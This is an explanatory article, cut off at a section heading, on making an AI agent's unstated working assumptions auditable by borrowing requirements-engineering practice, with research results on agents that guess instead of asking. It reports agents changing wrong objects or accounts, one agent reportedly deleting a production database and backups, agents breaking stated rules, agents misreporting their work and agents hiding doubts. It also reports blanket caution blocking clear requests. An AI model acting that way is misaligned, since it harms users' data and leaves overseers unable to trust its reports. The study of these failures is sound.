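# Making an AI agent's working assumptions auditable with practices from requirements engineering

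## What is a working assumption, and what makes it auditable?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by querying a database, editing files, running code or sending a message, and it keeps acting until it stops and reports. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out, and the agent fills the gaps with its own interpretations, often without mentioning them. Programmers have long had the same problem with customers' requests. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system must do and why, developed largely in response. Its practitioners record what they had to assume and which parts of the work depend on each assumption, so that someone can return to those parts if the assumption turns out to be false.

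After a person gives an agent an instruction, the model drafts a plan and issues a tool call. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next call. This loop repeats until the model writes a closing message. The action log is the record of the tool calls and their results, and it is written by the surrounding software, not the agent. The agent report is the agent's own written account of what it did, usually the closing message. The overseer is the person who must judge, correct or answer for the work, and in practice mostly reads the report.

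Suppose a marketing manager asks an AI agent to "remove inactive customers from the mailing list before Friday's campaign." The agent queries the customer table, finds 1,240 people who have not opened an email in twelve months, deletes their records on Thursday evening and reports that it has removed 1,240 inactive customers. That report may be accurate even if the manager wanted something else.

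A working assumption is anything an agent treats as settled although the instruction did not state it and nobody confirmed it. Some working assumptions are interpretive choices about what the instruction means, made where at least one other reasonable reading would change the result. Others are domain assumptions, statements about the world outside the software that must be true for the software to serve its purpose. Both kinds are implicit in the mailing-list instruction.

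| What the instruction leaves open | What the agent settled on | What else it could be | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as inactive | No email opened in twelve months | No purchase in two years | Interpretive choice |
| What "remove" means | Delete the customer's record | Keep the record, unsubscribe the address | Interpretive choice |
| When the deadline falls | Midnight on Thursday in the server's time zone | Midnight where the manager works | Interpretive choice, partly a matter of fact |
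| Whether a backup exists | A recent one does | There is none, or it is months old | Domain assumption |

The two kinds call for different checks. Only the manager can settle what she meant by "inactive", but whether a backup exists is a matter of fact that the agent could have checked. The deadline doesn't fit neatly into either kind. "Before Friday's campaign" refers to an event, and the campaign software presumably holds its start time, so an agent that looks it up has little left to interpret. An agent that instead takes "Friday" to begin at midnight on the server's clock has chosen an interpretation, and has also assumed that nothing in the campaign goes out before then.

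### Why a correct program can fail

The theory of domain assumptions comes mainly from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who developed it in the 1990s and gave it its fullest form in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" requirements are about. The environment is the part of the world where people will notice whether the software works. For example, a lift company's customers want the lift to come when they press the button, not a particular value in a memory register.

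Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three descriptions. A requirement, R, is a condition that people want to hold in the world. A specification, S, is a description of what the software must do at its boundary with the world, and it may mention only events and states that the software shares with its surroundings, such as a sensor signal or a motor switch. The third description covers what is true of the surroundings whatever the software does. Jackson labels it E, for environment; most later writers use D, for domain. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on "Four Dark Corners", draws the line by grammatical mood: requirements and specifications express a wish, domain assumptions state a fact. The three must then stand in this relation:

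S, D ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce the right side from the left. If the software does what S describes, and the world is as D describes it, then R holds.

Jackson's lift example shows how such a deduction works. The passenger wants the car to stop at the floor, but the software can only switch a motor and read a sensor. The specification is therefore to set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait until the floor's sensor comes on, and switch the motor off. Whether this brings the car to the floor depends on facts about the machinery. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops, so the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears until the car coasts for 12 inches, the car halts 3.75 inches too high and passengers trip over the step. Testing the program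 against S would not find the fault, because the software still satisfies its specification.

Jackson insists that D and S must entail R, meaning that R follows from them with no further knowledge of the environment. A mere implication, "if D and S, then R", would be one more claim about the world that someone would have to justify separately. Entailment is a demanding standard, and it helps an auditor because a missing assumption shows up as a step in the argument that does not follow.

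The standard teaching example comes from aviation. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing and is dangerous in flight, so designers want software to block it in the air. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, lay the case out for students as follows:

- R: the aircraft can engage reverse thrust if and only if it is moving on the runway.
- D1: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
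- D2: the wheel sensors give pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- S: the software allows reverse thrust if and only if it detects pulses.

Together, the equivalences imply R. But on a wet runway an aircraft can hydroplane, with its wheels sliding on a film of water instead of turning, which makes D1 false. If the pilot then commands reverse thrust, the software blocks it, which is correct according to S.

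The example is based on a real accident that was more complicated. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, and a crew member and a passenger died. According to the official report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), reverse thrust depended on compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, not on turning wheels. Compressing each shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg. The ground spoilers, wing panels that help to hold a landed aircraft down, required either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The crew landed fast, with a strong tailwind, and banked to the right against the crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only after the left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The crew could not override the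 lock.

So the domain assumption that failed was closer to "an aircraft that has landed has its weight on both legs" than to "an aircraft on the runway has turning wheels". The logical point still holds after this correction, but the causal story is weaker, because the investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause and listed the design of the braking systems among the things that affected the crew's actions. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde rightly writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from a wrong domain property. The classroom version also leaves out the report's finding that the bump of the right gear gave the pilots the false impression that both gears had touched down. The pilots had therefore made a wrong assumption too, and nothing in the cockpit procedure revealed it in time.

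When the deduction fails, Godfrey and his co-authors teach students three possible repairs: make the software do more, establish more about the world, or require less. They also advise assessing how likely each domain assumption is to fail and how serious the consequences would be. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes laws of nature, which don't need rechecking, from domain hypotheses, which usually hold, and from expectations, which concern how people will behave and which no machine can enforce. He gives the example of a handbrake that releases itself when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to set off. That assumption can fail on a hot day, because the air conditioning also speeds up the engine.

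The mailing list example has the same structure. R is that no inactive customer receives Friday's campaign, and S is that the agent deletes, by midnight on Thursday, every record with no opened email in twelve months. R follows from S only with assumptions from D. One is that the campaign software draws its recipients from this list at the moment of sending; if it copied them on Wednesday, the agent's deletions won't affect who receives the campaign. Another is that recorded email opens track real activity, much as turning wheels had to indicate that the plane was on the runway. A customer whose mail program blocks tracking images can read every message and still look inactive.

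This deduction doesn't depend on the backup, because the campaign goes to the right people whether or not a backup exists. The backup matters for a different requirement, that the manager can undo a mistake, which she never stated because it was too obvious. Many agent failures probably follow this pattern, where the agent meets the stated requirement but not an unstated one.

### When the requirement itself is a guess

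Zave and Jackson's scheme assumes that someone has defined the requirement R precisely, but nobody has done so for the mailing list. Defining "inactive" by opened emails gives a different requirement from defining it by purchases, and an agent can construct a valid deduction for the one the manager did not mean.

Jackson warned that everyday words can be ambiguous. An airline's staff talk about flights all day, he points out, yet it is hard to say whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two flights can be combined into one. His remedy is the designation, a written rule for recognising what a term refers to. The rule "genetic mother", for example, makes clear that *mother* excludes stepmothers. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, credits Zave and Jackson with the point that vague terms lead to erroneous interpretations. But engineers write designations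 beforehand, and the practice gives no method for finding a rule that an agent has already applied without writing it down.

A more recent definition starts from that end. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, presents a system that has a language model list the assumptions in generated code, and defines an implicit assumption as a proposition that meets three conditions:

1. The prompt does not state it.
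2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but would yield meaningfully different code, which Wu takes to mean code that behaves observably differently on at least one input the prompt allows.

One of Wu's examples is a familiar programming exercise, which is to find two integers in a list that add up to a target. A seven-line solution by the model GPT-4o returned the positions of the two numbers rather than the numbers themselves, and when no pair existed it returned an empty list rather than raising an error. The prompt specified neither choice. Another prompt asked for a login system, and a typical solution stored passwords with MD5, a weak and outdated hashing method. Such code can pass every test its developer runs and still be unacceptable to the developer, which Wu calls "working-but-wrong". Wu blames the loss of intermediate steps.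 When people moved from requirements to design to code, they had a chance to notice ambiguities at each step. Wu quotes the software engineer Mary Shaw, who observes that casual programming by prompt skips the step from "the language of the world" to the language of the machine.

The older theory lacked the second condition, which locates the assumption in the behaviour of the finished code. An auditor therefore need not find out whether the model ever internally represented the choice. The third condition separates choices from necessities, and an auditor can test for the difference by looking for an input on which the two versions behave differently. The earlier definition of an interpretive choice extends the same idea from code to results of any kind.

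Wu's definition does not replace the concept of a domain assumption, however. Deleting 1,240 records without first exporting a copy meets all three conditions for an implicit assumption, since exporting first would also have satisfied the instruction. But whether a backup exists is a fact about a storage system, and reading the code will not reveal it.

The third condition is also easy to meet. Even the order in which a program lists its results can meet it, and that order usually matters to nobody. A narrower term, "consequential choice", covers only choices that would cause material loss or a different conclusion if the overseer would have chosen otherwise. Deleting instead of unsubscribing is consequential if the manager needed the purchase histories. Using the server's time zone may not be consequential if the campaign starts at noon.

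### Four tests of auditability

A working assumption is auditable when the overseer can discover it, trust the account of it, see what it affected and still do something about it. An assumption can meet some of these four conditions without meeting the others.

**The choice is recorded.** The natural form is an assumption record, a structured entry that states the choice, its alternatives, its grounds, what depends on it and its status. For the mailing list, an entry might define "inactive" as having opened no email in twelve months, name purchases as the alternative measure, cite the available database column as the grounds, list the deletion as what depends on it, and mark the assumption unconfirmed. A report that the agent "removed 1,240 inactive customers" doesn't record the choice, and readers can easily overlook the omission. Jackson noticed that readers who meet an undefined term in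 a doubtful statement tend to adjust their idea of the term before they challenge the statement. A manager surprised by the 1,240 may well conclude that "inactive" covers more people than she had thought.

**The record is accurate.** An entry that gives twelve months when the query used six is worse than none. Readers can check some of this against the action log, and a report is faithful if the log and the resulting files support its claims. But even a log can mislead a reader about the world. Jackson recalls the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut while it was open. The indicator showed only whether current was flowing to the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the valve's position. Similarly, a log line confirming that a database accepted a delete command does not establish that the customers are off the list that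 will be used to send the campaign.

**The record is linked to what depends on it.** A traceability link is a recorded connection between two items, such as an assumption and the code that depends on it. According to Van Lamsweerde, these links are worth keeping because when an assumption stops being valid, the specifications that rely on it must change too, and somebody has to know which ones. If the manager answers that she meant purchases, she should be able to follow the links to the query, the deleted records, and any summary that used the new customer count.

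**A person can find and use the record in time.** This depends on the overseer's schedule as much as on the agent. An entry about a consequential choice is hard to find among eighty entries about file names and date formats, even if it is accurate and linked. The overseer also needs to read it before the agent acts. If the manager reads on Thursday afternoon that the agent is about to delete records and has not checked for a backup, she can fix the problem with one sentence. If she reads the entry on Monday, after the deletion, and there is no backup, she can identify the exact assumption that led to the loss but cannot recover the records.

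## How often do agents guess instead of asking, and what does it cost?

An agent that notices a gap in its instruction can ask before it acts, or it can pick a reading, tell the overseer which one it picked, and carry on. Asking takes time at the start, because the marketing manager has to stop what she is doing to answer. If she spends Thursday in meetings, the agent sits idle while the deadline approaches. If the agent states its assumption instead, she only has to read a line when the guess is right, but when it is wrong, someone has to redo the work and anything that already depends on it.

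In practice, agents often choose one interpretation of a task without asking or saying so. This carries the same risk of rework as stating the assumption and proceeding, but the overseer discovers a mistake later or never. Most of the experiments below measure this silent guessing.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for when an agent may act. For each claim behind the act, the agent must have observed that it holds, had the user settle it in answer to a question, or disclosed it while the user can still undo the act. Often the agent can check a claim itself instead of asking. It can "proceed and state the assumption" only if the act can be reversed, so that option isn't available for the Thursday-evening deletion if there is no backup.

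### What agents lose by not asking

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects, with tests that check whether a fix works. The model GPT-4o cut each issue down to a vague summary. The paper compares agents given the full issue, agents given only the summary, and agents given the summary and allowed to question a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user. It was given the full issue and told which files needed changing, and it replied that it didn't know when the issue didn't contain an answer.

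The agents almost never asked questions without a prompt telling them to. The researchers therefore required the agents that had a simulated user to ask, and every model then solved significantly more issues than it had from the summary alone, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

Compulsory questions don't reveal whether an agent knows when to ask, so the researchers gave each agent either a full issue or a summary, with a prompt that permitted questions. The table shows how often the agent failed to ask when given a summary ("missed") and how often it asked when given the full issue ("needless"), under a neutral prompt and under one that called questions critical to success.

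| Model | Neutral: missed | Neutral: needless | Strong: missed | Strong: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything but made Deepseek-v2 ask less, for no obvious reason. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. The test was also fairly easy, because an agent could do well just by reacting to the difference in style between a vague summary and a detailed bug report.

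Perhaps an agent overlooks gaps because it is also editing code. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used a separate agent to detect missing information by following the history of the work while another agent did the editing. On an underspecified version of the same benchmark, the pair solved 69.4% of issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. Vaughan (2026), summarising the paper's June revision in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, reports 54.8% for an agent that could not ask and 70.4% for one that had the full issue. The pair therefore reversed nearly all of the drop in solved issues caused by the missing detail.

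The pair also chose fairly well when not to ask. It asked questions on 68.8% of the issues. On the rest, it solved 76.9%, almost the same as the 77.6% that the agent that could not ask solved on those issues. These figures imply that the pair solved about 66% of the issues where it did ask, compared with about 44% for the agent that could not. Timing may explain part of the gain. The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the work, after it had presumably committed to an approach, whereas the pair asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages.

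Agents also do worse on other tasks when information is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports results on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of issues from large codebases in several languages. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.81–0.83 when given the missing information and 0.46–0.63 without clarification, though the samples were small.

### Acting on the wrong thing

A wrong guess about a software issue usually produces a patch that fails its tests, but on a live system it can destroy data. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident that year at the company PocketOS, where an agent working on a staging environment (a copy for trying out changes) reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. The instruction had not enforced the boundary between staging and production.

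Ji and colleagues' benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or silencing an alert. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. They kept the environment and the correct action the same, and a program compared the system's state before and after each run. The agents didn't need approval for any action.

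Vagueness about the object did the most harm. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and stayed within scope. At the vaguest level, where a phrase like "the old one" might fit several candidates, the figure was 8.6%, and 75.1% of the runs changed a wrong object. Over all wordings, agents that acted hit a wrong object or went further than the task required in 55.8–67.8% of cases, depending on the configuration. (The abstract gives this as a share of all runs, which is a slip. The share of all runs was 27.0–46.3%.)

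How often an agent asked depended mainly on the model, but also on the software it ran in. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit tool, but they didn't test this.

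Agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, which makes sense because an agent that sees four stale branches can ask which one the user means. Higher stakes had no such effect. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs where the damage would stay local and in 64.0% of runs where it would spread, perhaps because knowing that an action is dangerous doesn't by itself give an agent a specific question to ask.

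The newest models guess less often than earlier ones when their tools show that more than one record matches a request. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, published in November 2026, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, for example, and two reservations match. Of 36 earlier agents, 6 went ahead in more than half of their runs on tasks like this when the search listed both records, and 23 did when it displayed one record and a count of two. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra opened the second record every time they saw such a count, and never went ahead. But when the search returned one record and no hint of another, the same three models went ahead in 93–100% of runs.

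More caution would not have fixed this. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read is the same whether there is one match or two, the agent is equally likely in both cases to act before asking its first question. It can question every user or trust every record, but it can't ask only when there are two matches.

Agents can also guess instead of asking in customer service. The researchers modified tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from retail customers, by adding a second customer with the same name and zip code. The benchmark's lookup returns only the first match. When that match was the other customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without having questioned whose account it was. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth of conversations. A replacement lookup required the customer's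 street and checked it before returning any account, which by design eliminated these errors for truthful customers who knew their street. Task completion was 66.5% with the replacement, about the same as the 66.0% with no second customer.

A smaller experiment by Zhao and colleagues bears directly on whether agents that proceed on an assumption also state it. They told 13 earlier agents that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to undo it. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

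### Why good coders miss ambiguities

There is only weak evidence that models that program better also ask better questions. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems and wrote down the question that would recover each detail. A model could ask one question at a time or submit its code, and GPT-4o judged whether each question matched one on the list.

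Matching questions score higher the earlier they come. One asked at turn *i* scores 1/log₂(*i* + 1), which is 1 for the first turn and about 0.63 for the second, and the total is divided by the best possible total for that number of turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more of the problems in their complete form than GPT-4o (48.8% against 35.0%) but had a lower question score (0.12 against 0.22). It asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem, when the deletions called for about 1.65. With extended reasoning before answering, its question score stayed at 0.12 and its success on the incomplete problems fell from 38.2% to 34.3%.

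Detection also varied with the kind of ambiguity. Three of the five models tested without extended reasoning caught every gap about numerical precision and two thirds of those about units. No model caught more than 12.5% of the gaps about comparison rules, such as how to break ties, and three never asked about the order in which operations take effect. Percentages like 12.5% and 66.7% suggest that some categories had only a few cases, so the ranking is tentative. It is still plausible, because a reader can spot a missing unit from the sentence alone but has to think of a tie to notice that the rule for breaking it is missing.

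The benchmark probably understates what models notice. In one of the failures that Fang and colleagues present, they deleted a sentence guaranteeing that a stack of cards never runs out, but the guarantee still follows from the remaining text, which specifies 100 cards and at most 100 operations. The program failed because the model misread a clear instruction and started with an empty stack. No needed information was missing, so the model's failure to ask a question doesn't show that it overlooked a gap.

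Newer models haven't clearly closed the gap. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on the same benchmark in October, at a low reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the listed questions, Grok 4.5 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Of the questions GPT-5.5 asked, 59% matched one on the list. Adding a separate agent to detect missing information, as in *Ask or Assume?*, raised GPT-5.5's coverage only to 20% and cut its share of matching questions to 34%. That approach's large gain on software issues may therefore depend on having a codebase to explore, where gaps emerge during the work.

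A model can write code well and still miss an ambiguity, because writing code requires only one workable reading of the instruction, while noticing an ambiguity requires at least two. A capable programmer also fills gaps with plausible defaults, so no error prompts a second look. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting, and in which direction, while CodeLlama-70B sorted the items by ID in ascending order without asking.

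Training may add to the problem. Ji and colleagues argue that rewards for finishing tasks favour action over restraint. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked unless forced to, sometimes used its own knowledge to guess the missing details correctly. A correct guess counts as a success on a benchmark, but the overseer still doesn't learn that the agent made a choice.

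### What misread intent costs developers

Benchmarks remove details on purpose, so they can't show how often vague instructions cause trouble in ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026, including 5,785 from the public SWE-chat collection. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to extract from the transcripts 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done.

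In 26.95% of the episodes the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44.10% of those the developer had left something important out of the prompt. One developer, for example, asked for pagination (separate pages to click through), and the agent built infinite scrolling. The agent therefore guessed wrong about a vague instruction in about 12% of all episodes (26.95% × 44.10%). This estimate is rough because GPT-5.4's labels for causes matched the human experts' only 72% of the time.

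A larger group of complaints had little to do with ambiguity. In 38.33% of episodes, the agent broke a rule the developer had explicitly stated, and asking better questions would not have prevented most of these violations. In 22.58%, the agent misreported its own work, which is a separate problem for anyone who relies on its reports.

Most episodes took developers' effort and reduced their trust but did not damage the system. Damage that was easy to reverse occurred in 8.44% of episodes, and damage that was hard to reverse occurred in 11 of the 16,118. The transcript includes a resolution for only 9.33% of episodes. The agent corrected itself in 2.99% of those, and nearly all the others needed the developer to object first. Tang and colleagues doubt that developers' objections will remain a reliable safeguard as agents work for longer in the background.

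The method can only count guesses that someone noticed. Developers can't object to the agent's choice between two readings if they never learn that it made one, and these are the guesses that an assumption record would need to expose. A benchmark with known requirements can catch some of them. *SWE-RPG* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one in which failure to recover unstated requirements accounted for 24.5–46.0% of all agent failures across three agent frameworks and six models.

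### Why agents can't just ask about everything

If agents were told to ask whenever they were in doubt, most of their questions would be wasted. In *CONTRA*, Fang and colleagues had models generate as many questions as they could for each problem, then discarded those that were irrelevant, were already answered, or had no detectable effect on the program. The remaining questions covered half of those on a reference list, which contains only details that annotators had deleted. Only 22% of the remaining questions matched a listed one, so a person would have had to answer four or five for each match. Because the list is limited to deleted details, some of the unmatched questions may also have been worth asking, but the person would still have had to answer just as many.

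Asking more questions doesn't reliably improve an agent's work. With the separate detecting agent from *Ask or Assume?*, Kimi K2.6 asked on 87% of issues and averaged 8.71 questions per issue, according to Vaughan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.06 on the issues where it asked, and both solved 69.4% overall. According to *HiL Bench* (2026), an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. People also stop paying attention. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests.

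Blanket caution has a similar drawback. When Zhao and colleagues added a line to the prompt limiting agents to what the user's words authorised, the share of runs in which the earlier agents acted on one of two matching records fell from 54% to 9%. But most of those agents also became much less likely to act when only one record existed and the request was clear.

Some questions can't help, because the person doesn't know the answer or the answer doesn't distinguish between the possibilities. In the retail experiment, the two newest models changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about it. Ten of those changes followed a customer's answer that could not distinguish between the two accounts, and none followed an answer that could. In the software experiments, Deepseek-v2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug was unlikely to know. Claude Sonnet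 4 searched the code first and asked about what it could not find there, and it got nearly as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

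## How do software engineers record assumptions and trace them to the work?

If an agent can't usefully ask about every gap, some of its assumptions will stay unconfirmed, and the overseer needs a way to find them later. Over several decades, software engineers have tried various ways to record such assumptions.

| Form of record | What it contains | Who writes it, and when | What it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
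| Assumption comment | One assumption, with a type | A programmer, while coding | The code around it |
| Assertion or contract | A condition that must hold at some point in a program | A programmer, while coding | The code that relies on it |
| Goal model | Goals, who must achieve them, and what could prevent it | An analyst, before design | Higher goals and software operations |
| Assurance case | A claim about a system, with its evidence and assumptions | Safety engineers, usually before release | Test results and analyses |
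| Design rationale | A question, possible answers, and reasons | Designers, during discussion | The chosen answer |
| Architecture decision record | One decision and its circumstances | A development team, when it decides | The records it replaces |
| Traceability link | The identifiers of two related items | Whoever adds or changes an item | Both items |

### Comments and assertions in code

*Assumptions Management in Software Development* (Lewis, Mahatham and Wrage, 2004) describes the most direct tool for recording assumptions and tracing them to the work, a prototype from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. A programmer writes each assumption as a comment in the source code, with a type and a description in plain English. The five types are control (the order in which parts of the program run), environment (the machines and software around it), data (what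 the inputs and outputs look like), usage (how people will run it) and convention (which standards apply).

A separate program then searches the code for these comments and copies them into a database. It adds the project, file, method, line number and author, so readers can trace each entry to the code beside the original comment. New entries start as "not validated". The project manager decides which roles may judge each type of assumption, and someone in one of those roles marks the entry valid or invalid and can add a note. The database keeps the history of these verdicts.

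The team used the tool on its own code and discussed the entries every week. One programmer had assumed that the combination of an assumption's type and description would be unique and could identify the entry in the database. The reviewers rejected this because programmers often copy and paste code, and two identical comments would get the same identifier. But most of the rejected entries were about what a requirement meant, which the programmers had guessed because nobody was available to answer their questions.

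These entries state the choice, its status and its location, but omit the alternatives and grounds found in the assumption record described earlier. The location is only a rough guide to what depends on the assumption, because a wrong identifier in one file can affect every program that reads the database.

Programming languages offer a stricter form of record. An assertion is a condition that the program checks as it runs. A contract states what must be true before a piece of code runs (its precondition) and what will be true afterwards (its postcondition). Lewis and colleagues see both as ways to record assumptions, but note that contracts usually come from a specification, whereas programmers make assumptions because the specification leaves something out.

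In one of their examples, a method compares two positions in a file. If the positions are on different lines, it returns the difference in lines. If they are on the same line, it returns the difference in columns divided by 1,000,000, which is a fraction smaller than one as long as no line has a million characters. The programmer recorded this assumption in a comment, which helps only if someone reads it. If it were written as an assertion, the program would report the first line that was too long.

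But an assertion can test only what the program can observe. In the mailing list example, an assertion could check that every deleted customer had opened no email for twelve months, but it would pass even if the manager had meant customers who had bought nothing in that time.

### Goal models and obstacle analysis

By the time a programmer records an assumption in a comment, much of the design may already depend on it. KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", is a method for finding assumptions earlier. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) demonstrates it on a safety system for a nuclear power plant. The analyst looks for statements of purpose in the customer's description, asks "why?" to find the higher goals behind them, and asks "how?" to break them into smaller goals until a single agent can achieve each one alone. An agent in KAOS is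 any person, device or program. A goal assigned to the software is a requirement, and one assigned to a person or device is an expectation.

The analyst then specifies the operations the software must perform and notes, beside each operation's conditions, which goal they serve. An engineer can use these notes to find out why a condition is there.

First drafts of such models tend to assume that everyone and everything behaves well. Obstacle analysis is a systematic way to look for exceptions: the analyst negates an assumption, then searches for conditions that would make the negation true. The automatic handbrake mentioned earlier, an example from van Lamsweerde, is small enough to work through. The goal is that the handbrake releases if and only if the driver wants to set off. Because a controller can't detect a wish, the design relies on three statements:

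- The handbrake releases if and only if the engine speeds up.
- The engine speeds up if and only if the driver presses the accelerator.
- The driver presses the accelerator if and only if he or she wants to set off.

The controller is responsible for the handbrake statement, and the other two are assumptions. The analysis of the one about the engine goes as follows:

1. **Negate the assumption.** Either the engine speeds up when nobody is pressing the accelerator, or the driver presses the accelerator and the engine does not speed up.
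2. **Search for causes.** Starting the air conditioning makes the engine speed up, even if nobody touches the accelerator.
3. **Check that the cause can occur.** Drivers do sit in parked cars with the engine running and turn on the air conditioning.
4. **Judge its likelihood and harm.** It is very likely on hot days, and a car parked on a slope could roll away.
5. **Change the design.** Van Lamsweerde suggests either adding an exception for the air conditioning to the release rule or having the driver signal in some other way, such as with a button.

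The analyst would also look for causes of the opposite failure, where the engine doesn't respond to the accelerator. That would only leave the brake on, so it may need no change. The two repairs in step 5 have different drawbacks. If the controller ignores engine speed whenever the air conditioning is on, the brake won't release for a driver who wants to set off on a hot day. A button avoids this but gives the driver another thing to do.

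Van Lamsweerde and Letier define an obstacle formally. Let G be a goal, Dom the known facts about the domain, and O a condition. O is an obstacle to G if

{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G and Dom ⊭ ¬O

where ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not". In words, O and the known facts together imply that the goal fails, and the known facts do not rule O out. The definition also makes clear how far the method can reach. An analyst who doesn't know that air conditioning speeds up the engine cannot derive the obstacle, and van Lamsweerde and Letier acknowledge that even a formally complete search is complete only relative to what people know about the domain.

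The same analysis works for expectations of people. In the nuclear plant, the software sends a signal to inject coolant when the water pressure is low. An operator can block the signal during normal start-up and cool-down. The model assumed that the operator would press the block button only at those times. Negating this assumption gives the obstacle that the operator presses it at the wrong time. Van Lamsweerde and Letier resolve this by having the software ignore the button when the pressure is above a certain level, because the plant cannot be starting up or cooling down at that pressure. In case the operator forgets to lift the block afterwards, they also have the software lift it automatically once the pressure rises past the same level.

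*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung et al., 2025) applies this approach to people who oversee generative AI. In its example, a law firm's AI assistant suggests changes to contracts, a paralegal approves them and a senior lawyer supervises. The analyst first describes what each person can see and control and what authority they have, then looks for mismatches. The paralegal is responsible for approving each change but may be unable to find out what it is based on. This is an obstacle to the goal that she validates every change, and recording it makes human review an explicit assumption that can fail. To overcome the obstacle, the paper derives requirements for both the software and the people. The assistant must show its sources, its confidence and a short reason for each suggestion, the paralegal must check this evidence before approving, and the lawyer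 must audit the assistant's logs from time to time.

Mao and colleagues tried the extended method with 24 participants, 17 of them students. Each participant analysed one medical scenario with an ordinary goal-oriented method and another with the extended method. Two experts rated the results on a five-point scale without knowing which method had produced them. The extended method scored higher for consistency and for visible links between the elements of the analysis (4.46 against 3.67 on both), but about the same for completeness (3.67 against 3.63). So it seems to have helped people organise their concerns more than find new ones. Everyone used the extended method second, so practice may explain some of the gain.

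Safety engineers draw a similar tree, called an assurance case, when they need to convince someone else, such as a regulator, that a system is safe. It has a main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence such as test results at the bottom. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common format for these diagrams, the engineer writes each assumption in an oval marked "A" and attaches it to the claim or reasoning step that relies on it. The oval shows a reviewer that the engineer has deliberately offered no evidence for the assumption. For a handbrake with a button, the claim that a parked car stays put might rely on the assumption that nobody leans on the button by accident. An assurance case gives the engineer an obvious place to record that assumption, but doesn't help them think of it.

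### Records of decisions

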